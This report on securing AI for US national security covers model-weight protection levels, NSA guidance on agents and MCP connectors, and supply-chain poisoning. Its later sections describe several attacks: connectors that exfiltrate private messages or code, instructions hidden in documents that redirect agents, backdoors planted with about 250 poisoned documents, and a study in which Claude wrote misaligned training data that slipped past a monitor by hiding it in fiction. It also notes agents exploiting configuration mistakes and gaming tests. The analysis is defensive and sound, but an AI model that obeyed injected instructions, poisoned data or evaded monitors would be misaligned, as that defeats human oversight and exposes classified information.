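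The NSA announced new measures against this threat at the end of September 2026, under Executive Order 14412. In early December, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the change to quantum-resistant encryption immediately, because delay exposes sensitive information and raises costs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that, according to the agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the call came ahead of a CNSA 2.0 deadline on 1 January and that officials saw no immediate threat. The NSA's call also came within days of the reports of a requested pause in AI research on code-breaking.

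The NSA also wants what it calls crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. This may be the most useful part of the advice for AI data centres, since operators buy expensive equipment in large batches and would not want to discard it because one algorithm was broken.

The risk from recorded transfers depends on what the weights contain. A commercial model loses value as better ones appear, so a copy that an attacker can't decrypt for ten years may be nearly worthless by then. The weights of a model trained on classified cables could stay sensitive for as long as the cables do.

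### Isolated networks and guarded buildings

At SL5, a company keeps all weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves. Data leaves encrypted, on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights (20 gigabytes for the example model).

RAND also caps the total data leaving the isolated network at a fixed 50 gigabytes a month, which seems rather generous compared with the SL4 limit. The cap would allow 600 gigabytes a year, enough for the compressed copy of the example model, so the reviewers matter at least as much as the cap.

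Isolation can also fail. Malicious software has crossed into isolated networks on USB sticks, and researchers have made disconnected computers transmit data through their speakers and memory chips. At SL5, staff therefore physically remove or disable speakers, cameras, antennas and USB ports, while at SL4 they may disable some of these through configuration settings instead.

A model that serves customers can't run on an isolated network. For production, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device similar to the hardware security modules that hold the most important encryption keys on the internet. The device would store the weights, answer requests and allow limited further training, but would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. A large model runs on many chips at once, and nobody had settled how such devices would share weights quickly without creating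 a way to steal them.

Guards and locks become stricter in step with the digital measures:

- At SL2, guards admit only authorised people to the data centre, and staff log visitors.
- At SL3, at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Staff sweep the premises often for intruders, for example every hour, and routinely for unauthorised devices, for example every month.
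- At SL4, no one person or pair of people can reach the machines without further approval. Phones and laptops stay away from the protected area, and the company's hardware has at least a room of its own, which RAND suspects would rule out standard cloud services.
- At SL5, several armed guards are on duty at all times, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

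Cables are worth checking because, as RAND points out, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Several other SL4 and SL5 measures were missing in 2024. RAND described a particularly large gap in hardware auditing for network cards and AI chips. It also thought popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because the software depends on so much outside code. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, that the work needed to reach it might take around five years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

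### Copying a model through its answers

Even SL5 hardware would not have prevented the distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned of in September 2026. RAND acknowledges that its proposed device would not protect against abuse of a legitimate interface, because the device is meant to send out answers.

Most of the defences are forms of monitoring. At SL3 a company limits how many requests each account can make and looks for unusual volumes and patterns. It adds up activity across each customer's sessions and across all customers, because a distiller may spread the work over many fake accounts. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the answers and may suspend the account. At SL4 it can also make small random changes to outputs, which ideally interfere less with ordinary use than with training a copy of the model.

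RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of the others on its scale. A careful distiller can look much like a busy customer, and tighter limits also annoy legitimate customers. Protecting the weights well thus does almost nothing to solve the problem that the September warning describes. If anything, it gives a rival more reason to try distillation.

### Training methods and other know-how

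A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, August 2026) extends RAND's scale to this knowledge. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, including ways of designing, training and running models. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

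A stolen training method can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights immediately provide one working model. Insights like these methods are also harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable take only a few sentences to explain. An output limit can't stop them from leaking in conversation. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

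The paper lists 44 attack vectors. Most carry over from the 2024 work, but six are specific to insights, such as drawing employees into revealing conversations, reading screens over their shoulders and exploiting what former employees know. Experts consulted for the paper rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers of every class. They judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit ordinary mistakes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

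A separate scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, uses the same five classes of attacker and builds on the protection of weights. Some of the measures are:

- **ISL1:** the company keeps experimental models off the public internet and runs software that detects attacks on important computers.
- **ISL2:** it encrypts the disks of devices that hold insights and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it.
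- **ISL3:** it labels documents by sensitivity, divides research into formal compartments with access lists, and bans personal devices for AI research.
- **ISL4:** it gives each compartment its own encryption keys, uses quantum-resistant algorithms where appropriate, shields sensitive rooms against radio emissions and bans coding assistants that send data to outside vendors.
- **ISL5:** it confines work on the most sensitive insights to approved secure sites, keeps staff from working in more than one top compartment, and may house them on site.

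Staff vetting is also much stricter at the upper levels. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. The paper takes no position on which insights deserve protection.

ISL3 and above closely resemble the compartments that intelligence agencies use for secrets, and they share a drawback. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments are meant to prevent that. The authors expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights. Their experts disagreed partly along professional lines. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states.

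### Where the leading developers stand

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that companies do not publicly state their security levels. The speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on some SL4 measures.

That estimate is one person's impression and may be out of date, but it fits the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that many leading developers may already have the measures at the bottom of the insight scale. If the estimate is roughly right, the laboratories are partly protected against criminals and insiders but could not expect to withstand a determined operation by a major intelligence service.

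A company's published rating of its own security would be welcome but hard to interpret. RAND warns that judging which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial. Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a company with excellent encryption can still fail because of one unguarded door. Test results would be more informative. At SL4, RAND wants software inside the protected area to keep trying to send itself out, and a team with experience of foreign intelligence services to attempt the theft by hand. An outside assessor could check whether a company runs such tests and what they find, without publishing details that would help a thief.

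The SL5 Task Force has been doing research and building prototypes to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that AI companies could adopt, according to the Substack article *Securing AI from exfiltration*. The article also describes the laboratories' security teams as wanting better protection but trying not to slow down development.

### The case for government help

The main argument for government help is that a company would struggle to defend itself against a state that will spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. Intelligence agencies know how such operations work, and much of that knowledge is secret. At SL5, a company would buy hardware only from suppliers it had vetted thoroughly and that were recommended by a highly reliable source, such as the national security agencies. A company also has too little reason to pay for all this, because much of the harm from a stolen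 model could fall on other people. The voluntary partnerships in NSPM-11 already offer some of this help.

Cost is an obvious objection. SL4 alone requires a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers, and SL5 adds custom hardware that nobody had built as of 2024. If the public paid, most of the benefit would also go to a few rich companies. The cost may still be reasonable for models with serious military or intelligence value, but would be hard to justify for every large model.

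Slower research is a more serious drawback, because a country that protects its models so heavily that it falls behind has gained little. Reducing the number of copies barely slows researchers, but isolated networks and travel restrictions change how they work every day. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most, so a government that required SL5 for every system would be acting on contested evidence.

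Open models can make it less worthwhile to protect weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models that are publicly known are completely open, and RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. Heavily guarding a closed model is also hardly worth the expense if a free one can do nearly the same things. This argument becomes weaker as the gap between the best closed and open models widens, and it doesn't apply to weights that contain secrets.

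Government help therefore seems easiest to justify for a small number of models, mainly unreleased ones that are well ahead of anything public and those trained on classified material. These models also have few users, so isolation and tight output limits would cause the least disruption. Slow measures, such as secure buildings and new hardware, have to be decided on years before the models that will use them exist. A laboratory that accepts the help would also have to show its weak points to the NSA, whose job includes breaking into computer systems.

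## Controlling who and what can reach the system: the NSA's deployment guidance

Someone with a valid login can get secrets out of an AI system without accessing its weights. Three NSA papers deal largely with this risk. The first, from April 2024, is mainly about the people who use and run AI systems. The other two, from spring 2026, are about AI agents and the software that connects them to other tools. All three are advisory, though the CNSS could make parts of them binding on national security systems.

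### Access for people

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run an externally built AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It doesn't apply to an office that only subscribes to a chatbot. The NSA (2024) said the guidance was intended to support defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

Much of the advice applies ordinary computer security to AI, starting with permissions. Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. For example, it might let analysts query the model and engineers install new versions. But a job title alone doesn't distinguish between two analysts who have access to different compartments. Attribute-based access control, which the NSA prefers where feasible, decides each request based on facts about the person, the data and the circumstances. A rule might let a user search a file only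 if she holds a Secret clearance, is on the access list for the file's compartment and is working at an approved terminal.

That comes much closer to need-to-know, the principle that even a cleared person should see only what their work requires. It also means somebody has to record those facts for every user and file and keep them up to date.

The NSA recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor login, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine login page. It also recommends that administrators use separate, specially protected workstations. An administrator may be able to rewrite the model's instructions, switch off its filters or connect it to a new archive. If they also read email on the same computer, a malicious attachment could give an outsider all those powers. The NSA recommends requiring two people to act together to access the weights themselves.

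Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside the network. Older designs often trust any request from an internal machine. Under zero trust, the document archive checks each request from the chatbot's server as carefully as one from outside, so an intruder who takes over the chatbot doesn't automatically gain access to the archive.

The NSA also asks for logs of the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. Operators should watch for users who try to extract data from the model, either directly or by piecing it together from many answers. Backups of the logs should be impossible to alter. On a classified system these logs would be extremely sensitive, because they would contain every user's questions and the model's answers, possibly from every compartment. Anyone who could read them all would have wider access than most analysts. The NSA advises encrypting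 logs but doesn't discuss dividing them by compartment.

### Clearances and insiders

Login checks establish who somebody is, but not whether they are trustworthy. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement and they have a need to know. Executive Order 13587, issued in 2011, required agencies to set up insider-threat programmes if they use classified networks.

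The 2024 guidance adds no vetting rules for people who work on AI. To detect insider threats, the NSA recommends software that analyses how each account behaves and flags anything unusual. It would probably flag an engineer who suddenly starts copying model files at night, but probably not an analyst who asks a few more questions than usual, all within her permissions.

AI also makes it harder to work out what a disloyal employee has learned. With ordinary files, investigators can list the documents a suspect opened. An AI assistant might summarise forty documents in one answer, so the operator needs a record of which documents the assistant used.

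Many of the people who can alter a model work for private companies. The technology news site The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it.

Those clearances would cover the engineers in the secure environment, but not necessarily the many employees who built the original model, any of whom might have planted a hidden trigger in it. The government depends mostly on the company to vet those employees. The NSA's partnerships under NSPM-11 can help with the vetting if the company is willing.

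### Agents as users

An AI agent can open files and run programs, so an access system has to treat it as a kind of user. The NSA's main advice on this is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals agency. Six agencies in five countries wrote it together. The NSA (2026) released it on 30 April and encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures. The guidance is also meant for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it gives separate advice to those who develop, sell and operate agents.

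Excessive permissions are a central concern. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Staff review those permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them.

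In another scenario, an insider misuses an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write to almost any file. The insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs.

The agencies' remedies start with a separate identity for each agent:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, and a register lists the approved agents and their roles. Other systems refuse any agent that isn't on it.
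- Credentials expire when the job is done. For powerful actions, the agent receives them only when it needs them.
- A central service checks permission at every request, so an agent can't keep using a decision from the day it was switched on.
- Agents can't change their own privileges or write to the logs.
- A person approves actions that have a high impact, and the designers or operators decide which actions those are.

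Human approval is the weakest of these for a busy system. An official who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the logs are often huge and repetitive.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that rules out nearly all work on a Secret network. An agent that sorts classified files is handling sensitive material, even if an agency could argue that the agent is low-risk because it can't alter or send the files. Five weeks after the NSA released this advice, President Trump told the national security agencies in NSPM-11 to adopt AI quickly. The baseline practices he ordered will have to specify which sensitive tasks agents may do, and under what conditions.

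NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance on AI incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to limit the agents' access to what each task needs and to expect that they will often exploit configuration mistakes. NIST has also begun a series of posts on agents' identity and permissions, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

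### Connectors between agents and other software

Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic popularised in late 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, is for organisations that use the protocol in high-stakes or working systems.

Its main criticism is that MCP leaves security to whoever builds each connector. The protocol doesn't require a connector to link a session to an identity. Many connectors have no login, and those that have one often don't distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to delete it. MCP also has no standard way to pass on a user's role when two components connect. An archive may therefore be unable to check which analyst an agent is working for.

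A connector may also change what it does after the user approves it, without needing new approval. The NSA describes how researchers exploited this by linking a malicious connector to an assistant that already had a trusted WhatsApp connector. The malicious connector presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The assistant exposed the user's messages without notice or approval.

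In another case, users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave a connector blanket permission to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private projects and publish their contents in public ones. On a classified network, the equivalent would be copying a compartment's files into a folder that everyone can read.

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle and strictly separating those that handle national security information. Organisations should run connectors locally when they process private data, filter outgoing connections, and log every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. They should also treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if they have vetted the tool. This is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

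These cases show that the attacks can work, but the NSA doesn't report how often they succeed or how much its remedies lower that rate, so an agency couldn't use the paper to estimate the chance that a particular agent will leak. Better testing would help, but ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that results from existing tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

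### Secrets in the weights and in the answers

A model trained on classified reports may retain traces of them, which the reports' file permissions don't protect. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the government contractor Everforth ECS, describes several ways to extract those traces. An attacker can question the model repeatedly to test whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct an approximate image. Someone with the weights can analyse them directly.

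Everforth ECS, a contractor, concludes that a model trained on sensitive data inherits the data's classification, but its view is not a rule. The nearest general rule is the one on derivative classification in Executive Order 13526, which requires anyone who restates classified information in a new form to carry over the source's markings. The 2009 order doesn't mention model weights, and it is debatable whether a model's billions of numerical weights "restate" the reports it was trained on.

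Two more recent documents cover related questions. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), the March notice on classified information, defines a closed AI system as one whose behaviour changes only when developers or administrators modify it. Such a system doesn't learn from what its users type, but it can still contain secrets if its developer trained it on them. *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* describes the intelligence agencies' interim rules for adapting models they acquire. Agencies may use certain protected information to adapt a model only if the purpose and use comply with guidelines from the Attorney General, regardless of how secret the information is.

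The cautious approach would be to give the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data, along with every compartment involved. If the data came from ten compartments, only people with access to all ten could use the model. It is usually easier to let the model look up classified documents than to train it on them, because the secrets then stay in files with access controls. According to The Decoder, models had previously been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it.

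Even when a model looks documents up, it can reveal sensitive information by combining facts from them. Suppose one unclassified file lists engineers who will travel in March, another shows hotel bookings near a foreign port, and a third records a purchase of diving equipment. A summary of all three could disclose an operation that none of them mentions.

Executive Order 13526 lets agencies classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that itself meets the standard for classification. The nuclear-information rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also provide for classification "by association or compilation". Applying such rules to thousands of AI answers a day is difficult.

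According to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the NSA has recommended classifying an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level. Software can do this automatically by giving each answer the highest marking among its sources. But this method would mark the summary about the engineers as unclassified, because all three source files were unclassified.

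A human reviewer might notice the connection. *Getting Started With Classified*, from the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, requires staff to request a review of any new document in a potentially classified subject area, and only trained classifiers may decide whether it is classified. An assistant that wrote a hundred summaries an hour would overwhelm them. An agency could have people review only the summaries that leave the network or combine unusually many sources, but they might then miss a revealing summary based on only three files.

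### One question and two compartments

Suppose an assistant on a Secret network can search two compartments, Alder and Birch. Alder contains satellite photographs of a foreign port, including one of new fuel tanks. Birch contains reports from an informant in the harbour office, who says a submarine will arrive on 12 May. Ruth, an analyst with access only to Alder, asks the assistant when the port is likely to be busy.

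The safest design checks Ruth's permissions before it searches. The model receives only Alder files, so it can't leak the informant's report, no matter how anyone words the question. Ruth learns about the tanks but not the submarine. Her answer is incomplete, but need-to-know rules would limit what she learns even without AI.

This design depends heavily on correct labels. If somebody has pasted a paragraph from Birch into an Alder memo, the assistant will use it. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) recommends inventorying and tagging mission data as one of the starting points for classified AI projects. Permissions can also be out of date, as when Ruth left the Alder team on Monday and the assistant is still using Friday's list. And the permission filter can't remove secrets from the model itself. If engineers trained the model on Birch reports, or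 the assistant keeps notes from a conversation with a Birch analyst, the submarine may still appear in Ruth's answer.

Another design searches both compartments, drafts an answer and then removes anything Ruth shouldn't see. A simple filter would catch the word "submarine" or a sentence copied from the report, but it could miss advice to order new photographs for 12 May, which reveals the date without using the informant's words. Blocking that answer may not help either. If Ruth asks about each week in turn and the assistant refuses only for the second week of May, she learns nearly as much.

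Small error rates also add up. If an assistant writes 20,000 answers a day and one draft in twenty contains something the user isn't allowed to see, a filter that catches 99.9 percent of those drafts will still miss about one a day. The filter is more useful as a second check after a permission-based search, where it might catch the misplaced Birch paragraph.

The worst design is an agent that searches under its own broad account. The archive checks the agent's permissions, not Ruth's, and releases the informant's report because the agent has access to both compartments. The agent may have instructions not to tell her about Birch, but she might get around them by rewording her question.

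She could also cause a leak without meaning to. If an attacker has hidden instructions in an Alder document telling agents to copy everything about the port into a shared folder, Ruth's question could lead the agent to follow them. The log would show that the agent opened a Birch report, as it does many times a day, but might not show whose question led to it.

An agency can fix this by making the agent present Ruth's identity along with its own. The archive then releases a file only if both are allowed to read it, which here means only Alder files, and the log records both names. This fits the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners to check identity and permission at every request. But MCP doesn't require a session to be linked to a person, so the agency would have to make sure its connectors link them.

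This fix is harder to apply to an agent that works overnight for a team of ten, because no single person is asking the question. The strict solution is to let the agent read only what all ten may read, which could be very little. If it reads more, somebody has to decide which parts of its report each member may see, and the agency is again filtering answers after the model has mixed the sources.

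## Trusting the parts: the NSA's supply-chain guidance of March 2026

Checking Ruth's permissions does little good if somebody tampered with the assistant before the agency installed it. An agency usually builds only a small part of an AI system. It buys the model from one company and the chips from another, and downloads much of the software from public projects. The model's maker may have collected its training data from millions of websites.

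The NSA's main advice on these suppliers is largely Australian work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which also led the April paper on agents, first published it in October 2025. The revised edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), came out in March 2026 with the NSA and six other foreign agencies as partners, including those of Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It added advice on quarantining outside data and testing models' performance.

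The guidance is voluntary, and each organisation decides which measures to adopt. The table lists the main threat to each component, the checks the agencies recommend and what an organisation learns if the component passes. Firmware is the software built into a device.

| Component | Threat | Recommended checks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned or low-quality examples | Quarantine, scans, hashes, records of origin | The data match the published version, and the scans found nothing they recognise |
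| Model | Hidden triggers, or malicious code in the file | Safe file formats, signatures, performance tests | The file is the maker's, and the model behaved normally in the tests |
| Software | Flawed or fake libraries | Signatures, malware scans, a list of components | The package is the published one and has no flaw already on record |
| Hardware | Tampered drivers or firmware | Signed drivers and firmware, verified boot | The machine started with approved software |
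| Infrastructure | New connections that complicate firewalls | Separate management networks, logs | Administrators' traffic stays apart, and investigators have a record |
| Outside services | A provider's own weak security | Vendor assessments, audit rights, contract terms | The provider met the terms when somebody last looked |

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight in a trillion-weight model produces a completely different hash, and with modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a downloaded model's hash matches the one its maker published, the file arrived unaltered.

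An attacker who takes over the download page could replace both the model and its published hash. Digital signatures make this much harder. The maker signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker would have to steal the secret key as well.

But a signature can only reveal changes made after the maker signs. Suppose a company is building a translation model, and a foreign intelligence service publishes a few hundred web pages designed to make the model mistranslate any sentence containing a certain rare phrase. The company's software collects these pages along with billions of others, and the company trains the model on them, signs it in good faith and releases it. An American agency downloads the model, confirms that the signature is valid and installs it, even though the model was sabotaged before it was signed.

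The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges this limit in its guidance, noting that hashes and signatures verify only that data matches its source, so they miss changes made before publication.

### Where the training data came from

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with the FBI, CISA and agencies in three other countries, covers more of that earlier history. It recommends tracking the origin of data and every later change, known as the data's lineage. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who changes them signs the new version. Each signed version gets an entry in a ledger that people can add to but can't rewrite, and even permanently cropping a photograph requires a new entry. Staff check the database's certificate before every training run, and if the check fails they stop the run and audit the whole database.

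With such a ledger, investigators could find out who had labelled pictures of missile launchers "lorry" and which models had been trained on them. The ledger would not have prevented the sabotage, because an insider with a valid key can still sign a false label.

Lineage is much harder to establish for data from the web. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses that point to pictures on other people's sites. If the owner of a site lets its address expire, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures, an attack called split-view poisoning. The NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could often buy enough control of a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Hashes work well against this attack. If the curator published a hash of every original picture, a developer can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

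Hashes don't help against "frontrunning", in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before the site takes a public snapshot. The snapshot preserves the false text even if an editor removes it from the live page an hour later. Wikipedia takes these snapshots twice a month, and the NSA cites an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of the site this way. Suggested remedies are to copy pages in a random order or to freeze edits long enough for people to review them.

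Data collected from the web at large have no curator and no original version to compare with. The NSA suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the picture and caption appear together on many different sites. It advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use such data. Few agencies can follow that advice strictly, because the language models they buy were usually trained on web data.

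An agency therefore has to rely on the model's developer. The NSA advises customers to consider requiring developers to certify formally that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate fairly weak, since a developer that never looked for compromised data could sign it honestly. A developer's test results would be better evidence, and the NSA would like to see them, but it describes filtering at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor".

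### Quarantine and the evidence on poisoning

Under the March guidance, an organisation first puts outside data on an isolated system. Automated tools scan the data there for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and staff move it to internal systems only after it has passed. Isolation is a good defence against ordinary malware, but poisoned examples are harder to defend against because they may look harmless and an attacker may need very few of them.

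In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

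If the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of malicious documents, large models are easier targets, because their training data comes from more sources while the attacker's work stays about the same. Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text.

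The number 250 warrants caution, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

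Still, the results cast doubt on one of the NSA's remedies from May 2025, adding clean data until they "outnumber" the poisoned examples and their effect on the model fades. The NSA limited this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but the attack worked with only 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a model's fine-tuning data, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

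Adding clean data can make poisoning worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

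Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists. Nothing in those lists shows which of the two goes with German, and training favours the task. The clean lists rule out the task, so the model associates German with the name instead.

They found a similar pattern with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when an instruction asked it to. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction at about 7 percent, roughly the same as before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean, the rate was 16 percent.

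This is a serious problem for quarantine. An agency could train a test model on a supplier's dataset, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own clean data. Testing the final mixture would be better, but the testers would still have to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, so it is unclear how easily an outsider could cause this in someone else's training run.

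Attackers may also be able to practise against the scanner. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could test its attempts on the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

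The researchers deliberately made this game one-sided, and such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. A real attacker often wouldn't have access to the scanner, but a dishonest supplier could buy the same commercial scanner as its customer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such security tools but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

### Model files and tests

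Some model file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code may run as soon as someone opens the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 that found malicious files still reaching popular sharing sites undetected by security checks. The remedy is to use a format that can't execute code, or a setting that loads only the weights. This is probably the most worthwhile of all the measures, because it stops a whole class of attack and rarely has a significant drawback.

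Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights, in pieces that another program later puts together. Compressing the model or training it a little more can break up the pieces, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. Either step also changes the file, so the maker's signature no longer matches. The agency then has to sign its own version and add it to a registry of approved models, which the guidance recommends keeping anyway.

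None of these checks on the file shows how the model will behave, so the March revision recommends performance tests before use and at intervals afterwards. These tests can reveal crude sabotage or a gradual decline in performance, but a test set of 10,000 questions will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

An agency could instead run several models trained on different data and investigate when their answers differ. That might expose a trigger the first time an attacker uses it. It costs much more than running a single model, and it may fail if all the models learned from the same poisoned web pages.

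### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also covers details such as a model's known limitations and the sources of its training data. The agencies tell organisations to require both and keep them up to date. TechInformed, a trade news site, notes that the guidance also cites an existing format, CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials.

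These lists are most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned data, an agency with good records can quickly find the models that used it. But the supplier writes each list, and the customer usually can't tell whether it is complete.

With ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check a supplier's list of components by building the program from them and comparing its hash with that of the supplied copy. The guidance aims to extend this method, called "reproducible builds", to AI. But few customers could afford to retrain a large model, and training on thousands of chips rarely produces exactly the same weights twice.

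Detailed lists can also help an adversary. A full account of a leading model's training data would help a rival build its own model, so suppliers may reasonably want to limit who sees it.

The threats to software libraries are mostly familiar. Attackers publish malicious packages under names a letter or two away from popular ones. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also got a cryptocurrency miner. A signature can show that nobody altered a package on its way to the user, but it won't protect someone who chose the wrong package or installed a release that attackers had corrupted before its maker signed it.

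AI chips come with their own drivers and firmware, which give attackers more places to interfere. Under verified boot, each piece of software checks the signature of the next one as the machine starts. Verified boot can't reveal a flaw that somebody built into the chip, and this limitation is part of the auditing gap RAND described.

### When the supplier is the risk

All these checks work best with an honest supplier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to look into who owns and influences a supplier, since this can change. It also suggests contract terms that limit training on customers' data, give customers the right to audit and require continuity of service.

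Congress has gone further for some foreign suppliers. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to exclude from its systems AI from DeepSeek and other companies linked to China or other adversary countries. A ban by origin is easy to justify while nobody can reliably find a well-hidden trigger, but it is a blunt rule. An American company could build a product on an open Chinese model, and the Pentagon might learn of this only if the company listed the model in its bill of materials. The ban also does not stop a foreign intelligence service from poisoning an American company's data.

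NSPM-11 takes similar precautions against American suppliers by banning kill switches and unapproved changes. An agency with its own copy of the weights can help enforce the ban on changes by hashing them daily, which will reveal any change. If the model runs on the company's servers, the agency can't hash the weights and can only look for changes in the model's answers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

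A dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude probably prompted this rule. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance.

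Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

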